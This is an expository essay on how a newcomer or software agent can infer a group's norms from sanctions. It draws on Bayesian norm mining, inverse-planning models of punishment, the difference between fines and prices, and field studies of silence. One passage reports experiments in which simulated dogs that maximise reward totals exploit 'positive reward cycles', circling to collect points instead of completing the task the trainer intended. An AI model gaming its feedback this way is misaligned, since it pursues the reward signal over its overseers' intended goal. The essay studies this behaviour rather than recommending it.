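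The complaint still seems right in principle, since a learner cannot learn from sanctions that never happen. But this experiment mostly shows the harm done by false candidates. It also leaves unclear how much sanctions helped the Bayesian learner. Cranefield and colleagues report that sanctions raised precision and lowered recall in a test with 30% violations, yet they conclude that sanctions substantially improve recall.

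### Looking for norms between governments

In a simulation, researchers can compare a learner's answers with the norms they programmed. Murali, Patnaik and Cranefield (2020), in *Mining International Political Norms from the GDELT Database*, applied the Bayesian method to real governments, where nobody has a list of the right answers. GDELT is a database of events that software extracts from news reports, recording who did what to whom. Murali and colleagues took events between pairs of governments from June 2018 to June 2019 and linked those that appeared in the same news reports, which gave them 513,906 sequences.

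Each event belongs to one of 20 broad types, such as "consult", "provide aid" or "threaten". Murali and colleagues treated three types as sanctions: disapproving, rejecting and reducing relations. They left out threats and fighting because they judged these more likely to be acts that norms govern than reactions to violations. They then tested 1,640 candidate norms against a statistical model that predicts each event from the ones before it without using norms.

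They found 173 candidates more probable than the hypothesis of no norms, and 154 of these were obligations that apply only after some other event. The top candidate, however, was an unconditional obligation to consult the other government. Governments fulfilled it in 22.5% of sequences, and disapproval followed about 1% of violations. The second was an obligation to consult a government that has consulted you. Governments fulfilled it about half the time, and disapproval followed about 2% of violations.

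Murali and colleagues attribute the top norm's high score to how often governments complied with it, so the evidence for it is mainly about what governments do, which is evidence for a descriptive norm. The evidence from sanctions is doubtful too, because the method doesn't check what the disapproval was about. If neither government consulted the other and one criticised the other's tariffs, the method could count the criticism as a sanction for not consulting.

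In a test of the results, adding the top norm to the model without norms improved its fit to the real data but worsened its fit to all 58 artificial datasets generated from the model without norms. So the real data contain a pattern that this model missed, but the pattern need not be a norm. When two governments meet, each consults the other, so the apparent duty to consult in return may partly reflect how the database records a single meeting.

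Murali and colleagues found sanctions for every norm they inferred. They take this as some evidence that the norms are real, though they want social scientists to check. The evidence would be stronger if governments that failed to consult met with more disapproval than governments that did. Murali and colleagues don't report that comparison, and without it a sanction rate of 1% could just be the usual friction between governments.

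### How far the rule reaches

Suppose a learner knows that one rebuke in a library's reading room was for eating crisps, another for eating an apple and a third for eating a sandwich. Rule A forbids four acts: eating crisps, apples, sandwiches or soup. Rule B forbids those four and also drinking coffee, tea, juice or water. Both rules fit all three rebukes. Do the rebukes favour either rule?

That depends on how the rebukes reached her. Suppose first that each forbidden act was equally likely to be picked as an example, as it might be if a librarian chose examples at random to show her what the rule covers. Each forbidden act then has a one in four chance of being the example under rule A and a one in eight chance under rule B. Each rebuke is twice as probable under rule A, so three of them favour rule A by 2 × 2 × 2, or 8 to 1. If she began by thinking the rules equally likely, she should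 now give rule A a probability of 8/9, or about 0.89. If the rule also covered drinks, it would be a bit of a coincidence that all three examples were food.

Now suppose she is sitting in the reading room and the rebukes follow whatever violations happen to occur. Three people eat, the librarian scolds each of them, and nobody drinks. Both rules forbid eating a sandwich, so a person who eats one is equally likely to be scolded under rule A or rule B. Each rebuke therefore has a likelihood ratio of one, and the three together do not change her beliefs about which rule holds. The lack of rebukes for drinking is not a coincidence she needs to explain, because nobody drank.

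She needs to see somebody drinking coffee. If the librarian scolds the drinker, rule A becomes much less likely, and if nobody says anything, it becomes slightly more likely. With the rates used for the canteen, where people rebuke 30% of violations and 5% of innocent acts, one silence multiplies the odds of rule A by 0.95/0.7, or about 1.36. She would have to see seven undisturbed drinkers to match the effect of three evenly sampled rebukes.

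In an intermediate case, she only hears about the rebukes afterwards but knows that people there drink about as often as they eat. Under rule B, about half the rebukes should then have been for drinking, so three rebukes, all for eating, would again favour rule A by 8 to 1. A learner therefore has to know how often people did other things that could have been rebuked, as well as what they were rebuked for.

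### Why people learn rules about acts

The size principle is a preference for the smaller of two hypotheses that fit the examples. Psychologists have used it to explain how children learn words. A child who hears a new word for three Dalmatians, and for no other dogs, has reason to think it means "Dalmatian" rather than "dog". In *Rational Learners and Moral Rules*, Nichols, Kumar and colleagues (2016) apply the same principle to moral rules.

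The size principle is a proposed explanation for why people often learn rules about what someone does, and not about what happens as a result. "Don't drop litter" forbids only dropping it, while "Don't let there be litter" also forbids walking past litter you could pick up. If all the examples of violations are of people dropping litter, the size principle favours the narrower rule.

In some experiments by Nichols and colleagues, participants saw examples in which somebody did something that caused a bad outcome, and then judged new cases. According to the blog post *Learning social rules* (2016), participants extended the rule they inferred to other acts that caused other outcomes of the same kind, but not to people who merely failed to prevent the outcome. Other researchers have explained such distinctions by emotional reactions, or by an innate moral grammar like the one Noam Chomsky proposed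 for language. Nichols and colleagues argue that people can learn these distinctions from quite limited evidence, using the same kind of reasoning they use to learn words.

However, the size principle cannot be the whole explanation. Ayars and Nichols (2017) report in *Moral empiricism and the bias for act-based rules* that participants inferred a rule about acts from a single example of someone causing the outcome. In the reading room, one evenly sampled rebuke favours the narrower rule by only 2 to 1, so participants probably came to the experiment already expecting rules to be about acts. That expectation could be innate, but Ayars and Nichols suggest that people acquire it from experience, because most of the rules they have learned are about acts.

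Learners may also have a general expectation about acts that no example mentions. In *Rational rules*, Nichols offers a similar account of how people come to believe that whatever is not forbidden is allowed. This belief gives them a reason to choose rule A over rule B even when the size principle does not.

It is less clear how well the size principle serves people outside the laboratory. In an experiment, researchers choose examples to illustrate a rule, so participants can reasonably treat them as representative. Everyday rebukes depend partly on which violations people notice. The woman in the park may believe that visitors should pick up litter they come across, but it is much easier to notice one man dropping a wrapper than the thirty people who walk past it afterwards. If she scolds only people who drop litter, a learner who treats her rebukes as representative will infer too narrow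 a norm, one that permits walking past litter.

### Can any number of sanctions settle the rule?

Rules A and B are only two of the possibilities. In *Making It Explicit* (1994), the philosopher Robert Brandom argues that any finite set of acts or sanctions fits many different rules. The three rebukes in the reading room fit "no eating", but they also fit "no eating until the end of the month" and, if the three offenders were all under forty, "no eating by people under forty". More rebukes would eliminate some of these rules. But however many the learner sees, multiple rules will still fit them all and differ on what will be rebuked next.

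A Bayesian would reply that these rules do not start out equally probable. Suppose the learner's prior makes "no eating" a thousand times as probable as "no eating until the end of the month". The two rules predict the same rebukes until the month ends, so nothing she sees before then can change those odds. She hasn't refuted the second rule, but she has no reason to act on it. This works even if there are infinitely many strange rules, because she can give each more complicated rule a smaller probability, as in the series a half, a quarter, an eighth and so on, which never adds up to more than one.

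The learner also needs a preference for simple rules, because the size principle alone favours the narrowest rule that fits the rebukes. Here that rule is a list that forbids crisps, apples and sandwiches. If the three rebukes are an even sample, they favour this list over rule A by (4/3)³, or about 2.4 to 1, because the list forbids three acts and rule A forbids four. The learner will expect a rebuke for soup only if her prior favours a general rule about food over an arbitrary list by more than this ratio.

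This advice works quite well in practice, and the systems described above depend on it. Cranefield and colleagues consider six types of norm and Murali and colleagues consider 1,640 candidates, none of which expires at the end of the month. Limiting the candidates makes the search manageable, but neither system could discover a norm outside its list. Some real norms would look contrived to an outsider. Muslims who observe Ramadan don't eat or drink in daylight for one month of the year, with exemptions for travellers and people who are ill. The rule is simple to someone who has the concept of a fast, but a learner without that concept would need a long string of conditions to describe it.

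A rule's simplicity therefore depends on the concepts the learner starts with. A child who grows up in a group learns many of its concepts along with its rules, so her guesses about new cases will often match the group's. A foreigner has less reason to trust her sense of which rules are simple, and a robot's designer has to choose the robot's concepts.

The reply does not answer Brandom's main question, which is what makes one rule, and not any of the others that fit, the rule that a group actually has. A learner's prior cannot settle this, because the prior is a fact about the learner and the question is about the group's norms. If the group's members shared a sense of what is simple, they would go on to rebuke the same acts, which would help to predict their rebukes. That would not show whether the rebukes were right, since Brandom also holds that a whole community can be wrong about what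 its norms require. A traveller can try to avoid a scolding without answering his question, but she would need an answer to know whether a scolding was a mistake.

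## What the punisher wanted

The man who scolded the diner for leaving her tray could have kept quiet, spoken to her gently, or asked the manager to ban her for a week. The traveller can therefore ask why he chose to scold her. He may have been enforcing a norm, or he may have personally disliked clutter, held a grudge against the diner, or wanted to impress his friends.

People draw conclusions from a punishment even when they know nothing about the punisher. In *Crime Because Punishment?*, Bregant, Caruso and Shaw asked 270 online participants to imagine an alien planet. They told one group only that the aliens punish "blicking" and do not punish "gomping". In this group, 90% judged blicking morally worse and 92% judged it more harmful. A second group heard nothing about punishment but learned that the aliens dislike anyone who blicks, and 83% judged blicking worse. A third group learned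 that the aliens dislike blickers but don't punish them, and punish gompers but don't dislike them. This group split almost evenly over which act was morally worse, which suggests that participants treated dislike as about as good a sign of wrongness as punishment. However, 65% thought the punished act more harmful, and only 19% the disliked one.

Those participants had almost no other information, whereas observers usually know, or think they know, something about the punisher. *What people learn from punishment*, by Setayesh Radkani, Joshua Tenenbaum and Rebecca Saxe, begins with the student protests of spring 2024. When university leaders suspended protesters, some observers concluded that the protests had broken campus norms, while others concluded that the leaders were biased against the students' cause.

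### Working back from the choice to the motive

Radkani, Tenenbaum and Saxe explain such disagreements by inverse planning, which means working back from a choice to the goals and beliefs that would make it sensible. An observer has a rough idea of how someone in authority decides whether to punish. She uses it to infer which motives, and what view of the act, would best explain the decision she sees.

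Imagine that the canteen's manager can ignore an abandoned tray, ban the diner for a day or ban her for a week. The model gives each response three utilities, which are numbers for how good or bad its consequences are:

- U_self is what the response costs the manager or brings him. It is negative if he loses a customer's money and positive if he gets a bonus for each ban.
- U_target is what the response does to the diner. It is zero if he ignores the tray and more negative the longer the ban.
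- U_justice is how well the response fits the offence.

To calculate U_justice, the model first needs a measure of harshness:

harshness = η_w × wrongness − η_t × U_target + h₀

U_target is negative, so subtracting it makes a longer ban count as harsher. The constant η_w has to be negative because the same ban is less harsh when the offence is worse. Harshness is zero when the response is proportionate. If harshness is below zero, the response is too lenient, and U_justice equals the harshness. If it is above zero, the response is too severe, and U_justice is −γ × harshness. U_justice is therefore highest for a proportionate response, and γ sets how much worse it is to be too severe than too lenient.

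Managers differ in how much they care about each consequence. The model describes a manager's motives by three weights, and adds up the utilities accordingly:

U_total = α_target × U_target + α₀ × α_justice × U_justice + α₁ × α_self × U_self

The manager's selfishness, α_self, and his concern for justice, α_justice, each lie between 0 and 1. His bias, α_target, lies between −0.5 and 0.5. It is negative if he wants the diner to suffer and positive if he wants to protect her. The constants α₀ and α₁ are the same for everybody.

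The probability that he chooses a response is proportional to exp(β × U_total). He usually picks the response with the highest total but sometimes picks another, and the larger β is, the more reliable he is. Finally, the observer applies Bayes' rule to everything she doesn't know at once:

P(wrongness, α_target, α_justice, α_self | response) ∝ P(response | wrongness, α_target, α_justice, α_self) × P(wrongness, α_target, α_justice, α_self)

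The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". The last term is her prior, which covers both the act and the manager. Everything here is her own belief and may be false, including her idea of how managers decide.

A small example shows why it matters that she infers these things together. Suppose that bans neither cost the manager anything nor benefit him, so his selfishness makes no difference. He is either fair, and cares only about proportion, or spiteful, and cares only about hurting the diner. Leaving a tray is either a serious offence or no offence. With some convenient values for the constants, a fair manager imposes the week's ban 86.7% of the time if the offence is serious and 1.6% of the time if there is no offence. A spiteful manager imposes it 66.5% of the time in both cases. In 4,000 canteens, 1,000 for each combination, one abandoned tray apiece would lead to these numbers of week-long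 bans:

| | Serious offence | No offence |
|---|---|---|
| Fair manager | 867 | 16 |
| Spiteful manager | 665 | 665 |

A traveller who hears of a ban and knows nothing else is in one of these 2,213 canteens. The offence is serious in 1,532 of them, so her probability that it is serious should rise from 0.5 to 0.69. It should rise to 0.98 if she was already sure that the manager was fair, and stay at 0.5 if she was sure that he was spiteful.

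She can also learn about the manager. The probability that he is fair rises from 0.5 to 0.57 if she already knew that leaving a tray was a serious offence, but falls to 0.02 if she already knew that it was harmless. So two travellers who start with different beliefs about the offence can hear of the same ban, reason correctly, and reach opposite opinions of the manager.

### Daxing, jats and other inventions

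To test the model, the researchers needed to control what people believed before they saw a punishment, so they wrote six stories about imaginary societies. In one, Paji catches Tudo "daxing" and can take away all, half or none of Tudo's "jats". Participants used seven-point scales to rate how wrong daxing was and how just, biased and selfish Paji was. They gave these ratings before they knew Paji's response and again after each of the three possible responses. All participants were English-speaking adults in the United States, and 1,254 took part in the three main studies.

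The first study had 358 participants. Some versions of its stories described the authority as caring about justice or as not particularly caring, and others described the act as harmful or harmless. Overall, participants judged an act about 0.65 points more wrong if the authority punished it than if he did nothing. The difference was 1.28 points when they knew nothing about the act but believed the authority was just. In that case, a harsh punishment raised their ratings by 0.61 points more than a mild one.

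The researchers' claim that punishment "failed to communicate wrongness" when the authority cared little about justice seems too strong. Their estimates imply that punishment still made a difference of about 0.7 points, a little over half the difference it made when the authority was just. The difference fell below 0.3 points when participants had heard that the act was harmless. These participants changed their minds about the authority instead, rating him about 1.5 points less concerned with justice if he punished than if he did nothing. Participants who had heard that the act was wrong rated him 2.2 points more concerned with justice if he punished.

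The second study (535 participants) varied whether the authority was the target's ally, a competitor or neither. If a referee sends off his own son, spectators have good reason to think the foul was bad, because he would have preferred not to punish him. If he sends off a boy who bullies his son, they may suspect that he wanted to punish the boy anyway. Participants likewise learned more about how wrong an act was from punishment by an ally than from punishment by a competitor, and more from a competitor who did not punish the act than from an ally who did not. This pattern was clear when they knew nothing else about the act or the authority, but only marginally significant when they already believed that the authority was just.

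In the third study, 361 participants read about authorities who would lose something by punishing, gain something, or neither. The more an authority's choice went against his own interests, the less selfish and the more just he seemed. What he stood to lose or gain made no difference to how wrong the act seemed, but the researchers had told every participant beforehand whether it was wrong. This leaves open whether a newcomer learns more about a norm from a rebuke that leaves the person giving it worse off.

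### How well the model predicts people's judgements

The researchers fitted the model's constants to five of the six stories in the first study and predicted how people's beliefs changed in the sixth, leaving out each story in turn. The predictions correlated with the actual changes at 0.93 for wrongness, 0.96 for bias and 0.76 for concern for justice. The correlation for selfishness was only 0.32, but the authority neither gained nor lost anything by punishing in that study, so there was little to predict.

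A harder test was to keep those constants and predict the other two studies, which had new participants and new circumstances. For comparison, the researchers used ordinary linear regressions, with a separate one for each judgement. One set predicted changes in belief from the harm to the target alone, and another also used the cost or benefit to the authority. The correlations were as follows:

| Judgement | Inverse planning | Regression on harm to target | Regression on harm to target and effect on authority |
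|---|---|---|---|
| Wrongness | 0.87 | 0.70 | 0.69 |
| Concern for justice | 0.77 | 0.45 | 0.05 |
| Bias | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.67 |
| Selfishness | 0.65 | 0.21 | 0.49 |

This is impressive, because the inverse-planning model had to produce all four judgements with one set of constants, while each regression had to predict only one. But the regressions were at a disadvantage, because the inverse-planning model included participants' prior beliefs and these regressions did not. When the researchers added participants' prior belief about the quantity being predicted, inverse planning still did better in the first study. Even so, a regression of that kind cannot let the effect of a punishment on perceived wrongness depend on how just the authority seems. The comparison is good evidence that people's judgements about the act and the punisher depend on each other. It is weaker evidence that people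 reach those judgements by imagining the punisher's calculations, since a regression with the right interaction terms might have done just as well.

The model also did not account for two effects. Whenever an authority acted against his own interests, participants thought him more just than the model could explain. They also thought a disproportionate punisher was more selfish in general. The researchers suggest that people's ideas of selfishness and justice overlap more than the model allows. These correlations don't show how a particular participant reasoned, because each compares the model with averages over many people.

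A more serious gap for someone trying to learn a group's norms is that the model's just authority is never sincerely mistaken, because he fits the punishment to how wrong the act really is. Many real people are mistaken in this way. A tray-hater may be fair-minded, have nothing against the diner and nothing to gain, and still care about trays far more than anyone else in the room. Tan and Ong's simpler model allows for such people, but not for bias or for how severe a punishment is. A learner would need to allow for all three. The first model also leaves out punishers who set out to suppress conduct they know to be right, and the researchers say it would need to include them to explain how punishment could make an act seem better.

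The societies were also imaginary, and participants reported what they believed about daxing but had no chance to dax. The stories were about authorities, so it is unclear how far the results apply to one diner scolding another.

### When more punishment does not settle the matter

Observers who disagree after one punishment might come to agree after several more. In a fourth study, three new groups saw Paji catch somebody daxing on each of four consecutive days and take away all of that person's jats. The first group (57 people) had heard that daxing was harmful and wrong. The second (52) knew nothing about daxing but believed that Paji was just. The third (56) had heard that daxing was harmless.

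By the fourth day, the people who had heard daxing was wrong and the people who trusted Paji agreed about almost everything. Their average ratings were 0.05 points apart on daxing and 0.31 points apart on Paji's concern for justice. The people who had heard daxing was wrong and those who had heard it was harmless were still 2 points apart on daxing. They were now also 1.66 points apart on Paji, whom neither group had known anything about at the start.

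The canteen example shows how this happens. Suppose the same manager imposes four week-long bans for abandoned trays. A traveller who is certain that the offence is serious should raise her estimate of the probability that he is fair from 0.5 to 0.74. One who is certain that it is harmless should conclude from the same bans that he is almost certainly spiteful.

The researchers planted these disagreements themselves, and participants could not argue with one another as people in a real society would. Still, the result suggests that a learner with a mistaken starting point may not correct itself just by seeing more sanctions. If the traveller thinks the manager is spiteful, four more bans from the same manager may do little to convince him that the diner broke a rule. A ban from the diner's best friend could do much more, because spite would no longer be a likely explanation.

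### Punishing in front of an audience

Punishers know that people are judging them, and this gives them another reason to punish or hold back. Radkani, Tenenbaum and Saxe (2022), in *Modeling punishment as a rational communicative social action*, had already modelled the decision from the punisher's side. They start with a punisher who weighs the consequences for herself, for the target and for society, and they then add a term for reputation:

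U(with audience) = U(without audience) + α_reputation × P(desired impression | action)

The punisher estimates the last probability by imagining an audience that infers her motives from her action. Suppose she wants to look unselfish. If punishing costs her money, the audience will probably conclude she cares about something other than money, so a higher cost can make her more willing to punish. If somebody offers to pay her for punishing, she may refuse, because the audience might think she did it for the payment.

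Experiments by other researchers fit this account. In one, participants had 50 cents and could spend some of it to punish a person who had divided money unfairly with a stranger. They punished more often, and more heavily, when someone who would later decide whether to trust them was watching. In another, people were less willing to punish for a small payment than for none. When participants imagined punishing a colleague for insider trading, a small reward also made them less willing, but a very large one restored their willingness. Radkani and colleagues reproduced these patterns with the model, which shows that concern for reputation could produce them. But this is a weak test of the model, because they chose its numbers by hand for each experiment.

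Scolding can be useful evidence for a learner even when the scolder is trying to look good. The man in the canteen can impress his friends by scolding the diner only if he expects them to think that she deserves it. His scolding may be poor evidence of what he thinks about trays, but it is evidence of what he believes his friends think, and he presumably knows them better than the traveller does.

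### Is punishment a cost or a message?

All these observers treat a punishment as information. A learner could instead treat it as something unpleasant and try to avoid it. As Ho, MacGlashan and colleagues (2017) point out in *Social is special*, psychologists have often assumed that people learn from others' rewards and punishments in this second way, through the same mechanisms animals use to learn which actions have good results.

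The two kinds of learner can behave very differently. Suppose the traveller dislikes a scolding as much as two minutes' walking, and the hatch is a minute's walk away. If people scold 30% of those who leave their trays, leaving hers is on average as unpleasant as 0.6 minutes' walking, so a traveller who only minimises unpleasantness will leave it. She will certainly leave it if the room is empty. If she has instead taken the scolding to mean that diners ought to return their trays, and she wants to do what they ought to do, she has the same reason to return hers whether or not anyone is watching.

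Some methods for training software agents treat human feedback as a quantity. An early example is TAMER, which W. Bradley Knox and Peter Stone developed. A person watches the agent and gives it positive or negative feedback. The agent learns to predict how much approval each possible action will earn and chooses the action with the highest prediction, without inferring what the trainer meant to communicate.

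In *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements*, Ho, Cushman and colleagues (2019) looked for a situation in which a learner that only maximises points would go wrong. They asked people to train a virtual dog to follow a four-step path into a house without treading on the flowerbeds. If the owner gives 1 point for each step towards the house and takes away half a point for each step back, a dog that reads these as messages learns that forward is right and back is wrong, and it goes home. A dog that maximises points would collect only 4 by going straight home, but if it has ten steps, it can spend six of them going back and forth before it enters the house and collect 5.5. Ho and colleagues call a loop that gains points overall a positive reward cycle.

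An owner who expected the dog to maximise its rewards would avoid creating these loops, for instance by rewarding it only when it entered the house. In the first experiment, 39 participants each judged single steps by 24 dogs, responding with anything from a mild electric shock through scolding and praise to treats. Ho and colleagues also asked them which combinations of shocks, scoldings and treats a dog would find worthwhile. Judging by their answers, 36 of the 39 had still created at least one loop that would reward the dog for continuing to walk in circles.

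When Ho and colleagues repeated the experiment, 36 of the 40 people limited to physical responses created loops, as did 35 of the 40 limited to verbal ones. This suggests that the earlier result did not depend on scolding and praise being words, which naturally work as messages.

Further experiments used dogs that actually learned. Some added up their rewards, and others inferred from each reward or punishment which action the trainer wanted. The 180 people in the first of these experiments could teach both kinds to stay on the path, but only the dogs that inferred what the trainer wanted reliably went into the house. The others exploited the rewards given along the way. Their trainers did not cut those rewards, and even gave slightly more to the dogs that were best at planning how to collect them. In simulations, though, trainers who gave a large reward for entering the house and punished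 mistakes could teach every type of dog, including those that added up rewards.

Some details do not fit this account as well. In the first experiment, 16 participants rewarded the dog for any step onto the path, even in the wrong direction. Such rewards neither send a clear message about each action nor provide a sensible incentive. When another group trained a dog that performed perfectly for a week, their rewards shrank until the longest loop was no longer clearly profitable, although the rewards never disappeared. People may therefore adjust their rewards a little, but too slowly to stop a learner that tries to collect as many as it can.

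TAMER would avoid the simplest of these traps, because it considers only the feedback for its next action and does not plan ahead to collect more. So treating feedback as a quantity doesn't always lead to walking in circles. But the person giving the feedback usually means something by it, and a learner that ignores the meaning will learn the intended behavior only if the feedback totals happen to favor it.

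The dog experiments mostly involve rewards and people who have a definite lesson to teach. Sarin, Ho and colleagues (2021) studied punishment itself in *Punishment is Organized around Principles of Communicative Inference*, and found that people expect a harmless punishment to work as well as a harmful one if it conveys the same message. That expectation would make no sense on the view that punishment works only by being unpleasant, but people could be wrong about how well harmless punishments work.

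A learner of norms cannot reliably tell what a sanction means from how unpleasant it is. A tut on an escalator may express a norm that almost everyone shares, though it hurts nobody. A large bill can hurt a great deal without expressing any disapproval.

### When a penalty is really a price

A driver may pay the council £30 to park in the city centre all day, or £30 as a fine for parking on a pavement. She loses the same amount either way, but only the fine is a punishment. The legal scholar Robert Cooter drew this distinction in *Prices and Sanctions* (1984). A price is what people must pay to do something permitted, while a sanction is what the law imposes on them for doing something forbidden. *What's Really Wrong with Fining Crimes?* similarly distinguishes the burden that legal punishment places on offenders from the condemnation it conveys, and the all-day parking fee carries only the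 burden.

A learner will wrongly conclude that the city forbids parking if it treats every charge as a sanction, or that anyone may block the pavement for £30 if it treats every fine as a price.

People also make the second mistake, though it may not be a mistake. Bregant and colleagues describe a study by Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini at day-care centres in Israel. The parents had signed a contract agreeing to collect their children on time, but it set no penalty for lateness. Gneezy and Rustichini counted the late parents for four weeks, then introduced a fine at some of the centres of 10 shekels (about $2.72) for each child collected more than ten minutes late. Lateness at these centres rose steadily, and after 12 weeks nearly twice as many parents were late. When Gneezy and Rustichini removed the fine, lateness stayed at its new level.

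If the fine had only made lateness more expensive, parents should have become slightly more punctual. Gneezy and Rustichini conclude that parents had felt obliged to arrive on time, and that the fine made them feel they could pay to arrive late. This would also explain why removing the fine did not help, since parents who have come to see extra childcare as a service won't feel obliged to be on time again just because it is now free.

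Another explanation is closer to the inverse-planning model. Before the fine, parents did not know how seriously the centres took lateness. A parent who assumed that the centre matched its penalties to the offence would conclude from a 10-shekel fine that it considered lateness a minor offence. On this account, parents still saw the fine as a punishment, but such a mild one that they stopped worrying about being late. The rise in lateness alone does not show which explanation is right. It would help to know whether parents who had paid still apologised.

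The size of a penalty is a poor guide to which kind it is. Bregant and colleagues also describe Patricia Funk's study of Swiss cantons where voting had been compulsory and the fine for not voting was usually about a dollar or less. After five cantons repealed these laws, turnout there fell by 6 to 10 percent. Funk argues that the fines were too small to frighten anyone, so people must have been responding to what the law expressed. Citizens evidently didn't treat the fine as a price for not voting, but the study doesn't show what the fine contributed by itself, because the repeals also abolished the duty to vote.

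A learner could better tell a fine from a price by watching what happens after somebody pays. Paying a price settles the matter, so a driver who has paid to park can walk away with a clear conscience. Someone who has paid a fine may still face other people's disapproval. Suppose staff look annoyed with 60% of late parents who have paid if they think lateness is wrong, but with only 10% if they regard the payment as a fee. One annoyed look then favours a sanction over a fee by 6 to 1.

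How people treat someone who pays repeatedly could also help a learner tell a price from a punishment. A café owner is glad when a customer buys coffee every day, whereas a court tends to be harsher with a driver it has already fined three times for speeding. A price is often the same whether or not the person acted deliberately, but people usually punish deliberate offences more severely than accidents. A learner that understands language can also use the wording of the notice. "Late collection costs 10 shekels" describes a service for sale, while "Parents must not be late" states a prohibition.

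Even these clues may conflict, because the people involved may disagree. The owner of a day-care centre might be content to sell an extra half-hour for 10 shekels, while the teacher who has to stay behind thinks late parents are inconsiderate. A learner that considers only the fee will miss the teacher's disapproval, but her expression alone may not reveal that the owner allows parents to be late.

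## What it means when nobody objects

The traveller might eat in the canteen every day for a week without hearing anyone scolded for leaving a tray behind. This may be because nobody minds, or because everybody minds and nobody does it.

Stronger norms can make this problem worse. Suppose three canteens each serve 100 diners a day. The first has no norm about trays. Half its diners leave them behind, and people scold 5% of those diners out of bad temper, which makes two or three scoldings a day. The second has a norm against leaving trays, which one diner in ten breaks, and people scold 30% of offenders, so there are three scoldings a day. In the third, people scold the same share of offenders, but only one diner in a hundred breaks the norm, so a scolding happens about once every three days. A learner that counted scoldings would judge the first two canteens similar and conclude that people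 in the third cared least.

The learner would do better to divide the number of scoldings by the number of abandoned trays, which gives 5% for the first canteen and 30% for the others. But the third canteen has only one abandoned tray a day, so the learner would need weeks to estimate its rate.

### Unbroken, unseen or ignored

A lunch hour can pass without a scolding because nobody left a tray, because nobody noticed a tray left behind, or because someone noticed one and kept quiet. The traveller hears no scolding in any of these cases, but she should draw different conclusions from them.

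If nobody leaves a tray, she learns that diners return them, which is some evidence of a norm, just as avoiding a route was for Cranefield and colleagues' learner. She learns nothing, though, about how people respond to abandoned trays. If a diner leaves a tray while everyone else is looking at their phones, the abandoned tray is evidence against a norm, but the lack of a rebuke adds nothing, because nobody noticed. The lack of a rebuke is evidence only if somebody saw the diner leave the tray and could have spoken. Such an occasion is a sanctioning opportunity, and if no sanction follows, it is a silence in the strict sense.

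Suppose ten diners leave their trays and nobody says anything. The traveller again starts with a 0.5 probability that there is a norm against this. She assumes that her earlier rebuke rates, 30% with a norm and 5% without one, apply when somebody sees the act, and for now she ignores the evidence from the diners' own behaviour. If somebody saw all ten, the silences multiply the odds of a norm by (0.7/0.95)¹⁰, or about 0.047, and her probability falls to about 0.05.

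Now suppose that there was only a one in five chance that anybody saw each tray, and she doesn't know which ones they saw. The chance of a rebuke for each tray is then only 6% with a norm and 1% without. Each tray that passes without comment multiplies the odds by 0.94/0.99, ten of them multiply the odds by about 0.6, and her probability falls only to about 0.37. In general, if s is the chance that somebody sees a violation, and r₁ and r₀ are the chances that they then object with and without a norm, n violations without a rebuke change the odds as follows:

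odds afterwards = odds before × [(1 − s × r₁) ÷ (1 − s × r₀)]ⁿ

A rebuke still multiplies the odds by six, so the traveller's uncertainty about who was looking matters only when nobody objects. She therefore has to count how often somebody could have objected, as well as how often somebody did. After ten trays and no rebukes, the justified probability could be 0.05 or 0.37, depending on how often somebody was watching. A system that counts every silence as approval in effect assumes that somebody always was.

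She also needs to know whether the same people were watching each time, because the formula treats the ten occasions as independent. Suppose 30% of people always object when there is a norm, 5% always object when there isn't, and the rest never do. If one man sat beside all ten trays, his first silence shows that he isn't someone who objects, and the other nine add nothing. Her probability should then fall only to 0.42, as it would after a single silence.

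A learner can be too ready to explain away silence. If a traveller assumes that nobody ever sees anything, she could watch a thousand diners leave their trays without a rebuke, and the silence would not make her any less confident of the norm, though the abandoned trays themselves might. She should estimate s by watching where people look.

Cranefield and colleagues give their learner one probability that somebody notices a violation and another that they then sanction it, but the calculation uses only the product of the two. The learner therefore treats a town where people see half of all violations and object to a fifth of those the same as a town where they see a fifth and object to half. This does no harm if the product is right, but the experiments assumed that people object 98% of the time, and real people object much less often.

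### How often strangers object

In laboratory games, most people punish other players. Balafoutas and Nikiforakis (2012), in *Norm enforcement in the city*, cite experiments in which 88.6% of participants in Athens paid to reduce others' earnings. To find out what people do outside the laboratory, the two researchers and their assistants broke two norms, 150 times each, in the city's main metro station. The passengers did not know they were in an experiment.

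For the first norm, an experimenter waited for a passenger to approach along a corridor, walked ahead, and dropped a plastic bottle or a ball of coloured paper when the passenger was three or four metres behind. A second experimenter, pretending to read a newspaper, checked that the passenger had seen it. The other norm was to stand on the right of the escalator. An experimenter stopped on the left for about eight seconds, blocking the passenger behind, and ignored the first request to move.

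Six of the 150 passengers (4%) objected to the litter. On the escalator, 29 of 150 (19.3%) insisted that the experimenter move. Another eight asked once and gave up. Balafoutas and Nikiforakis were studying people who enforce norms even when doing so leaves them somewhat worse off, so they left these eight out. But a learner should count them, which would raise the rate to about 25%. Some requests, though, may have had nothing to do with a norm, since five of the 23 enforcers who answered questions afterwards said only that they were in a hurry.

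Balafoutas and Nikiforakis also surveyed 150 people waiting for trains. Of the 75 they asked about littering, 68 said it would bother them at least "quite a lot", compared with 34 of the 75 they asked about the escalator. So littering bothered twice as many people but drew about a fifth as many objections. A learner that measured disapproval by the rate of sanctions would rank these two norms in the wrong order.

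Fear explains some of this. Among people who said that littering would bother them but that they wouldn't confront the litterer, 71.9% gave the risk of retaliation as a reason. The figure for standing on the left of the escalator was 45%. Balafoutas and Nikiforakis suggest that passengers expect more trouble from a litterer because everybody knows that littering is wrong, so a person who does it anyway may not care what others think and may become aggressive. Someone standing on the left may not know the rule, which in Greece exists only in the metro.

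The survey may exaggerate how much people mind, since it is easy to tell an interviewer that litter bothers you. In the same survey, 18.7% said they would confront a litterer, over four times the proportion who did so in the corridor. But even if only half of the passengers minded, most of that half kept quiet.

If the traveller had watched all 150 acts of littering, she would have heard six rebukes. Her canteen figures would have led her to expect 45 if there was a norm and seven or eight if there wasn't, so she would have become practically certain that Athenians don't mind litter. If she had instead expected people to object 4% of the time with a norm and 1% without, the same six rebukes and 144 silences would have favoured a norm by about 49 to 1. Only her assumptions about how readily people object differ between the two cases. She can't just pick the figures that suit the result, so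 she has to learn from somewhere else how outspoken Athenians are.

### Disapproval that nobody hears

People who say nothing may still punish an offender by withholding help. Balafoutas, Nikiforakis and Rockenbach (2014), in *Direct and indirect punishment among strangers in the field*, compared passengers who could only confront someone who broke a norm with passengers who could also refuse to help that person. They found both kinds of punishment, but people confronted offenders less when they could also withhold help, and strangers did not reward those who spoke up.

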